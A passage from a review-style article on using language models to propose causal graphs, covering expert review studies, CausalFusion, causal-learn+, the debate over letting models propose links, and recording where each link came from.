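The researchers ran 20 discovery algorithms on the same data, and the results barely matched the reviewed graph. The best F1 was 0.16, and two algorithms recovered none of the graph's links. A graph that combined all 20 had an F1 of 0.11 and an SHD of 62.3, worse than 16 of the individual algorithms. The mismatch doesn't show whether the reviewed graph or the algorithms were wrong, because some variables had more than 70% of their values missing and every patient had gestational diabetes, so the data can't show what causes it.

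Most of the estimates in the paper come from the combined graph, not the one the clinicians reviewed. The reviewed graph was useful only for estimating admissions to neonatal intensive care. The combined graph contains an arrow from birth weight to pregnancy complications, and in the simulation based on it, complications were 33 percentage points more common when birth weight was low. But the complications include pre-eclampsia, which begins before the birth and can restrict a baby's growth. Only 4 of the 20 algorithms found that arrow, and a reviewer would probably have reversed it.

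The clinicians still told the researchers that seeing effects as numbers made them more confident in their care decisions, but as with the students, greater confidence is not evidence that the graph was right.

In another medical project, clinicians list the wrong links in a model's graph, and the researchers use that list and patient records to revise the graph. In slides on this work, Sriraam Natarajan compares two graphs that Claude drew from the same prompt about children in intensive care. One link pointed in opposite directions in the two graphs, and another was missing from one of them. A list of wrong links can be used to correct a reversed link but not to restore a missing one. Claude's answers to the same yes-or-no question also varied.

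### Drawing separately and then merging

In *A Hybrid Methodology to Bridge Expert Insight and AI Reasoning*, Izadbakhsh, Zarinbal and colleagues first had the experts draw causal loop diagrams of population change. Unlike the graphs in the rest of this field, these diagrams allow loops. For example, fewer births today mean fewer parents and so fewer births later.

Experts built one diagram in three group sessions and a workshop. The researchers then asked ChatGPT-4o for its own diagram. Some variables and directions in that diagram were ambiguous, and some loops didn't close, so they asked ChatGPT to revise or explain them. After merging the two diagrams, they had ChatGPT check the result against a collection of articles, reports and book chapters and give the relevant passage for each change it recommended. Finally, a panel of specialists reviewed the merged diagram.

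The panel's most important change was to add an "ageing chain", which system dynamics specialists asked for. It divides the population into four age groups and moves people from one to the next. Without it, the diagram did not show that today's births determine the number of possible parents about two decades later. The panel also refined the loops, the variable definitions and the boundaries between parts of the diagram.

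The experts drew their diagram before the researchers asked ChatGPT for one, so the model couldn't anchor them at that stage. ChatGPT's diagram was less independent, because its prompt included the team's starting hypothesis, which named urbanization and female education as reasons for falling fertility. Izadbakhsh and colleagues credit ChatGPT with adding feedback loops about education, urbanization and modernization. It may have worked out how these factors feed back on each other, but it did not identify urbanization and female education as causes on its own.

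They conclude that people and model together produced a better diagram than either could alone. The study can't support that conclusion, because it has no scores for the diagrams and no count of the links from each source. It does give a good example of something experts noticed that was missing from the model's output, the experts' own first diagram and a literature search.

### Experts as the answer key

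In *CausalFusion*, by Casadei, Bhaduri and colleagues at Amazon, a language model drafts a causal graph and revises it up to five times, using the results of statistical tests on it. Supply chain experts did not review any of the model's proposals, but they drew the reference graph for one of the two data sets, which covers the hours when a delivery station is full and can't take more packages. The other data set was a simulated online shop, for which the researchers wrote the true graph themselves.

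The table shows the SHD, so lower is better.

| Method | Delivery stations: first draft | After revision | Online shop: first draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nova Pro | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Amazon's Nova Premier | 11 | 17 | 5 | 18 |
| PC | 25 | – | 20 | – |
| LiNGAM | 22 | – | 15 | – |

Casadei and colleagues emphasize the models' lead over PC and LiNGAM, but those algorithms had only the data, while the models also had descriptions of the variables. The experts listed seven links for the delivery stations, so an empty graph would have an SHD of 7. Claude did only slightly better, and Nova Premier did much worse. Revision helped Nova Pro, made little difference to Claude and made Nova Premier much worse, as it relied more on the test results than the other models did.

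A log from one revision by Nova Pro shows where an expert could have helped. In the experts' graph, incoming packages add to the backlog inside the station, and that backlog makes the station full. Nova Pro had drawn an arrow directly from incoming packages to the full station, and removed it after tests suggested it was unnecessary. This was right because the effect is indirect, but the graph contained neither of the two links in the real route, so incoming packages were left unconnected to anything. Someone who works at a station would have known that packages have to arrive before they can fill it.

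Nova Premier's results are also a reason not to use a model's confidence to choose which links people review. It gave its delivery graph a confidence of 1.00, the highest of the three models, but had the worst SHD. Its answers were also consistent, with an average of 2 different graphs over 20 repeated runs on the simulated shop, compared with about 16 for Claude. A program that sent people only the links that had low confidence or varied between runs would have sent very few of Nova Premier's mistakes.

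The experts' graph may also have gaps. Its variables include the volume of packages due at a station and the station's utilization, which is defined as that volume divided by capacity. A change in volume must therefore change utilization, but the experts did not list this effect, and a model that correctly proposed it would lose a point. Experts can make such omissions when they describe a system they know well, so a reference graph needs review as much as a model's draft does.

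### Comparing people and models without known causes

Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025), in *CAN LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, compared causal graphs from people, statistics and language models on a data set of 400 rows about sleep and lifestyle. The statistical graph had arrows from occupation to age and gender. For the third graph, one language model proposed 12 links and another confirmed 10 of them. The models suggested that some pairs of factors, such as sleep and stress, affect each other, and the researchers chose the more likely direction for each of these pairs themselves.

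The researchers mainly measured entropy, or how uncertain a network's predictions are. The language models' network had the lowest entropy, which they interpret as greater confidence and precision. But a network can make firm predictions even if its arrows point the wrong way. The three tied graphs in the smoking example have the same entropy, though only one is true. The comparison with people is also weak because, by the researchers' own account, the experts who drew the human graph had limited knowledge.

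### A case where the answer is known

A study of novices had a better standard for judging answers, although it didn't involve a language model. Gururaghavendran and Murray's 2024 case study, *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference?*, used data from the Coronary Drug Project, a large heart disease trial. The question was whether taking their pills regularly made patients in the placebo group less likely to die. A placebo contains no drug, so the true effect should be zero. But people who take pills reliably also tend to be healthier in other ways, so the raw data show a benefit.

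A causal graph shows which of those differences to adjust for, and any effect that remains after the adjustment measures error. As an invented example, suppose the death rate of regular pill-takers is 10 percentage points lower than that of other patients. If adjusting for the variables chosen from one graph cuts the gap to 2 points and another graph cuts it only to 6, the first graph was more useful.

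Novices using the algorithms came close to matching expert knowledge in the simpler analyses. When the analysis had to track changes in patients' pill-taking and health over time, the algorithms selected variables that left more error than those the experts chose. This supports the study's advice that novices should not use the algorithms without expert help.

A language model might help novices with parts of the work, such as deciding the direction of causal links that an algorithm leaves undirected. It might also make them too confident, as GPT-4's text may have done to the six students. No published study appears to have tested novices using both an algorithm and a language model on this kind of problem.

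In *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation*, Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024) used the same trial to compare ways of drawing a graph. They recommend starting with a complete list of what predicts the outcome, before thinking about the treatment. A reviewer could make that list before seeing the model's proposals, then use them to fill gaps.

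Checking a graph against known null effects tests whether it leads to the right adjustment, but not whether each arrow is correct, because quite different graphs can lead to the same adjustment. Another limit is that the placebo result is famous among epidemiologists, so a language model's training data almost certainly included it.

### What a sound trial would compare

A trial of the whole workflow needs to compare at least three groups: people building the graph without a model, the model working alone, and people reviewing the model's proposals. CausalChat's study didn't test the model alone, and the gestational diabetes project tested only people reviewing the model's proposals. Not testing the model alone is the more serious omission, because the study then can't show whether reviewers make the model's graph worse. For example, people might get 70% of links right alone and 80% with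 the model's proposals, while the model gets 85% right by itself.

It would be worth splitting the third group in two, with half of the reviewers seeing each proposal immediately and the other half recording their own answer first. The difference between them would directly measure anchoring on causal links. All groups should have the same data and variable descriptions, so that a model doesn't do better simply because it had more information.

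The hardest part is finding an answer key to check the links against. Simulated data come with a true graph, but reviewers can't apply their knowledge of a subject to invented variables. Engineered systems are better, because the people who built a factory or a computer network know how its parts affect one another, and researchers can change one part to check. In medicine and biology, unpublished experiments would work. Their results are in neither the model's training data nor the reviewers' textbooks, so agreement with them would be real evidence.

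Researchers should assign links at random and vary the order of the tools, so that reviewers can't leave the hardest links for last. No reviewer should work on the same graph twice. The trial should include both specialists and people new to the subject, because the two groups may react differently, as they did in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues.

The trial should report separately how many false links people accepted, how many true links they removed, how many missing links they added and how many arrows they reversed, because a single score such as SHD would hide these differences. It should also record the time taken and ask for a confidence rating on each link, to check whether people were most confident when they were right. Estimating one known effect, as in the placebo study, would show whether the remaining errors matter in practice.

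Such a trial would need many more than six people, though still a feasible number. Suppose reviewers who see the proposal first accept 40% of the false links and those who answer first accept 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group would need to judge about 150 false links if every judgement were independent. But one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If each reviewer judged ten false links among a larger set of true ones, a modest correlation of 0.1 would raise the number to about 280, which would take 29 reviewers per group.

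## The dispute over whether a model should propose links at all

A trial like that could show whether reviewed proposals make a causal graph more accurate. Some researchers would still object to the proposals because they think a graph containing a model's suggestions no longer counts as evidence from data.

### Keeping the model out of the graph

Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that agents (language models that can run tools and carry out a task in several steps) may prepare data, explain methods and help interpret results, but must not supply links, directions, prior probabilities or constraints. The group is based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University and includes Peter Spirtes, one of the inventors of the PC algorithm.

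Their reason is that a link in a finished graph could come from a pattern in the data, a common belief in the model's training text, the wording of the prompt or an invented mechanism, and it is hard to tell afterwards which. Suppose a published graph shows S → R. The arrow looks the same whether PC or a model supplied it. If PC found the link, readers know that smoking and disease stayed associated at a fixed level of lung damage in these patients, but if a model supplied it, they may know only that many texts connect smoking with disease.

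They also worry that an agent could make small decisions that a user might never notice, such as dropping a variable, forbidding a link because of something in the literature, or directing an undirected link to make the graph easier to read. They propose five criteria to prevent this and built an online platform, causal-learn+, around them.

| Criterion | What it requires | In causal-learn+ |
|---|---|---|
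| Separation | Agents' suggestions stay outside the discovery step | Only algorithms such as PC, GES and LiNGAM run the tests and draw the graph |
| Visibility | Users can see the data preparation, assumptions and choice of method | Agents explain the options, and a change takes effect only if the user accepts it |
| Traceability | Each part of the graph leads back to data, settings, diagnostics and user decisions | The platform records suggestions, choices, settings and results separately |
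| Reversibility | Users can inspect or undo steps that an agent helped with | Zheng and colleagues don't describe how this works |
| User approval | Background knowledge never silently becomes a constraint | A user or domain expert has to approve every constraint |

On the smoking data, an agent might explain that LiNGAM is unsuitable because all three variables are yes-or-no, and recommend PC instead. PC would return S — D — R, and the agent would explain that the missing arrowheads mean the data allow several graphs, without adding arrowheads itself.

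Agents can still influence the graph without proposing a link. For example, an agent might suggest simplifying a hospital's 0-to-10 score for lung damage to "yes" or "no". Because the simplified score no longer shows differences in severity, PC could keep a direct link between smoking and disease that it would have removed using the full scores. Zheng and colleagues recognize that such choices affect the graph and leave them to the user. But Carnegie Mellon University presents the platform as especially useful for people without expertise in causal discovery, who are the least likely to foresee this effect.

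The paper's example is a personality questionnaire with 50 statements and nearly 20,000 complete responses. An algorithm found hidden variables that roughly match known personality traits. The researchers say an agent could point out that a group of answers resembles conscientiousness, but should not present the hidden variable as a confirmed trait. The graph comes from a 2024 study, so the example shows where an agent could help, but not whether people reach better conclusions with one.

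### Whether text can teach a model about causes

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, make a stronger claim, that language models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes. A language model predicts each word from the words before it:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A causal graph predicts each variable only from its direct causes. For example, rain makes the ground wet, and people therefore walk carefully. A language model predicting the words about walking takes the rain into account, although in the causal graph rain adds no information once the ground is known to be wet.

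This argument is weak because the formula is true of any variables in any order. The smoking data also satisfy P(S, D, R) = P(S) · P(D | S) · P(R | S, D). The last term equals P(R | D), so including smoking does no harm. A model that conditions on every earlier word can likewise learn that some of them don't matter. The formula also concerns the order of words, whereas a model that proposes S → D relies on what many sentences say about smoking, and doctors learn much of what they know about smoking from sentences too.

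Wu and colleagues have better evidence on how models read. They tested six models, the newest from 2024, on passages that described a cause and its effect. The models did better when the passage used words such as "because", and some did much worse when the passage gave the effect before the cause. Accuracy also fell as more text or more events separated the cause from the effect. These results are more relevant to a model that searches papers for evidence about a link than to one that proposes links from variable names.

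In another test, the models received 100 rows of numbers for three variables. They did slightly better when the researchers rounded the numbers to one or two significant digits, and their F1 fell to about 0.5 with more precise numbers. The researchers then added data to the prompts for 14 public networks. GPT-3.5 failed to produce a result on 11 of them, while GPT-4o's F1 rose on five and fell on nine. Like Zhou and colleagues' results, this suggests that a statistical program should compute the statistics.

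The F1 figures for these networks need careful reading. On Alarm, which has 46 links, GPT-4o without data had an SHD of 406, so it must have added at least 360 false links. Its F1 for the arrows could not exceed about 0.20 even if it had found every true link, yet the reported figure is 0.47. The researchers may have averaged the scores for linked and unlinked pairs. The SHD shows more clearly how bad the graph was.

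Their most relevant experiment tests whether data will catch a model's mistakes. They used GPT-4's claims about the 14 networks to adjust a statistical score, so that the data could in principle outweigh a wrong claim. In practice, the score rejected few of the wrong claims, probably in part because the data often can't show which direction is right. The score for S → D → R is the same as for S ← D ← R, so even a small adjustment in favour of the wrong direction would lead to the wrong choice. Better background text in the prompt reduced GPT-4's errors, but not because the score caught more of them.

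The researchers also say that adding a model's opinion to a statistical score is mathematically wrong. That is too strong, because Bayes' rule adds the logarithm of a graph's prior probability to the logarithm of the data's probability given that graph. The sum is valid if the model's number is a real probability, but GPT-4's erratic probabilities in Takayama and colleagues' test are good reason to doubt that it is.

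### Steering the search

The two critical papers disagree about how far the ban should go. Zheng and colleagues keep agents out of the search for a graph altogether. Wu and colleagues let a model suggest where the search should start, which links to try next, and which to remove when the graph contains a loop, as long as the final decision rests on a statistical score or test.

The tests used ten networks with 1,000 rows of data each. When a model narrowed down the pairs to search, it gave better results on medium and large networks than either of two standard statistical methods. On small networks, starting from independence tests worked best. When models suggested changes during the search, GPT-4's suggestions worked better than the standard random changes, while those from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 worked about as well as random ones.

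A model that steers the search can still determine which links the final graph contains and which way they point. If the model rules out a pair at the start and the search never reconsiders it, the final graph has no link between that pair. If the search starts from the model's suggestion, S → D → R, it doesn't move to the other two tied graphs because their scores are the same, so the final graph keeps the model's arrows. Hiremath and colleagues avoid both problems by using guesses only to set the order of tests, but their method can't learn a direction from the model.

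### The case for proposals

When data don't show which way a causal link runs, other information is needed to determine its direction. *Causal Preference Elicitation* describes COKE, a manufacturing method that uses expert knowledge and the order of events to learn graphs from data with up to 90% of the values missing. Language models are another possible source of information about direction. In the test on 26 disguised networks, they were better than the algorithms at identifying the direction of the true links they found.

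Experts are also scarce. Hiremath and colleagues argue that relying on people to specify constraints becomes mentally unmanageable and too expensive as graphs grow. If no expert is available, a ban on model proposals may leave a novice to work on an undirected graph without help.

Graphs that people draw by hand often have no better support than links proposed by a model. Tennant and colleagues found that health papers rarely cite literature for the arrows in their graphs. An expert's belief may also mix clinical experience with textbooks and habit, and readers can't separate those sources either. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless accept expert decisions as a legitimate basis for a graph. Treating experts differently has some justification, since they may know things about a particular clinic that no text contains, and they can answer for their decisions. But these are also grounds for asking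 experts for their reasons, which few published graphs give.

Supporters can say that a proposed link is only a hypothesis, and science doesn't usually reject a hypothesis because of where it came from. *CausalGuard* (2026) treats a model's answers as hypotheses. It asks the model whether each variable directly causes each other variable, turns the answers into probabilities, and uses these only to propose candidate graphs. It keeps every probability above 0 and below 1, so the model can't make any arrow certain or impossible.

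This defence works only if the hypothesis can be refuted. Enough data could refute S → R, but no amount of data of the same kind could refute a wrong direction between S and D. Models are therefore most useful for the proposals that data are least able to check, which a reviewer or an experiment has to check instead.

### One disputed link under both rules

Suppose a model proposes S → R in the smoking example. Under the critics' rule, the model would never have proposed the link, and the algorithms would decide whether it exists. Which rule works better depends on the circumstances:

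| Circumstances | Algorithms decide | Model proposes and a reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking acts only through lung damage, and there are plenty of data | The tests correctly remove the link | The reviewer may keep the false link because it sounds right |
| Smoking also has a small direct effect, and there are only 100 people | The tests will probably miss the true link | The reviewer has a chance to keep it |
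| Smoking acts only through lung damage, but an unrecorded childhood infection affects both lungs and disease | The algorithms draw a false link | The model and the algorithms agree, so the reviewer has less reason to doubt the link |

In the first case, the reviewer should see the test result and sample size next to the proposal, and the program could require a reason for overruling the test. In the second case, the reviewer would see from the same display that 100 people are too few to rule out a small effect. These cases suggest that the tests should carry more weight when there are more data.

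The third case is hard for both sides, because neither the variable names nor the data reveal the infection. An agent limited to giving advice could help by recommending FCI, but FCI might not determine whether the link is an arrow or a hidden common cause. The reviewer would need to know about the infection to settle the question.

### How four systems divide the work

The systems in this field fall between a model that draws the graph and a model that never touches it.

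| System | Who proposes links | Who orients them | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalChat (Zhang and colleagues) | GES or the user draws the first graph, and GPT-4 suggests extra variables | GES where the data allow, and otherwise the user, who can see GPT-4's ratings | The user can change anything |
| Ankan and Textor | Statistical tests pick out pairs with an unexplained association | An expert, or a language model in the expert's place | The expert can answer "no link", and later tests can remove a link but not reverse it |
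| *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* | Independence tests decide which pairs may have a link | The tests, together with directions that the model gives in all five of its answers | The tests can block a direction by removing the link first |
| causal-learn+ (Zheng and colleagues) | Algorithms | Algorithms, within any constraints that the user has approved | The user can reject an agent's suggestion or change the assumptions |

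None of the four lets a language model alone decide that a link in the original data exists. They differ mainly in who sets the directions that the data leave open. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* gives that job to the model and treats human input as optional, but reports no experiments on that input. In CausalChat, a person decides after seeing the model's opinion. In causal-learn+, the links stay undirected unless a person approves an assumption that settles their directions.

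The barrier in causal-learn+ is a platform rule, since the underlying algorithms accept constraints from any source. In one comparison, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* passed a model's claims to a PC variant as fixed background knowledge, citing causal-learn, the open-source library behind the platform. This made the graphs more accurate on average. Critics could accept that result and still object, because readers can't tell from a more accurate graph which of its arrows the data support.

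### What approval adds

Under Zheng and colleagues' ban, a model may still suggest assumptions about the order of events for a user to review, and a constraint may enter the analysis if a user or expert explicitly approves it. In the smoking example, an agent could suggest that smoking comes before lung damage. If the user agreed, the algorithm would return S → D → R. A reviewer who accepted the model's proposal of the link S → D would get the same graph.

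The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether approval is an effective check. Reviewers who see a suggestion before forming their own view tend to agree with it, and they could do so as easily for an assumption about time order as for an arrow. Zheng and colleagues call for interfaces in which experts approve assumptions before the analysis, but haven't tested whether approval catches mistakes. Asking the user "Which came first, smoking or lung damage?" before the agent offers an answer would be safer than asking the user to approve the agent's answer.

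Approving a general assumption can also have wider effects than approving a single link. A rule that smoking comes before every other variable would set the direction of all of smoking's links at once, including any the reviewer hadn't considered. The platform should show which arrows depend on each assumption before the reviewer accepts it.

### Recording where a link came from

Both sides want a record of why each link is in the graph. Zheng and colleagues ask for one that separates data, assumptions, agents' recommendations, users' decisions and the algorithms' output. Existing systems do part of this. The argumentation method in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* lets a user inspect which claims it accepted and rejected. But it also allows the model's prompt to include an expert's knowledge, in which case the record can't separate the expert's contribution from the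 model's.

CausalChat uses dotted lines for variables and links that come from GPT-4, but not for directions that a user took from GPT-4's ratings. In its example about cars, a user directs the link between cylinders and displacement after seeing GPT-4's ratings, and the line becomes an ordinary green arrow. Green means a positive effect, so a reader of the finished graph can't tell that the data didn't determine the direction.

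In *GENESIS*, Thorat, Kolla and colleagues (2026) make the record a requirement, which they call decision traceability. Their system labels every link with the evidence that kept it in the graph. This can be statistical evidence, an explicit argument from a language model acting as a judge, or a check of each variable's Markov blanket. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes it independent of all the others. The check keeps a link if each variable is in the other's blanket according to both the data and a language model.

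With 1,000 rows of data, every link on all five test networks had a label. On Asia, 78% of the links rested on the blanket check and 22% on the judge. On Child, 42% rested on statistics, 46% on the blanket check and 12% on the judge.

A complete set of labels doesn't fully explain the graph, however. A language model proposes every candidate link and its direction, and the label gives only the reason for keeping the link. The blanket check can't confirm a direction, because the three tied graphs in the smoking example have identical blankets. In Thorat and colleagues' results for the Cancer network, the arrow from smoking to cancer has the blanket check as its label, but its direction came from the model. Their definition doesn't require labels for links missing from the final graph, although a missing arrow is a stronger claim than a present one.

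A better record would list whether a link exists separately from its direction. For smoking and lung damage, it might show that PC and GES found the link in 1,000 rows but that the data did not determine its direction. It might also show that a model proposed S → D, and that the reviewer had already given the same answer because the patients started smoking years before their first abnormal scan. For smoking and disease, it would show that the model proposed a link and that the tests and the reviewer rejected it.

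Readers who don't trust a model's proposals could then remove every direction that has no other support and see whether the conclusion changes. In the smoking example it would, because without the directions the data can't show whether giving up smoking would reduce disease.
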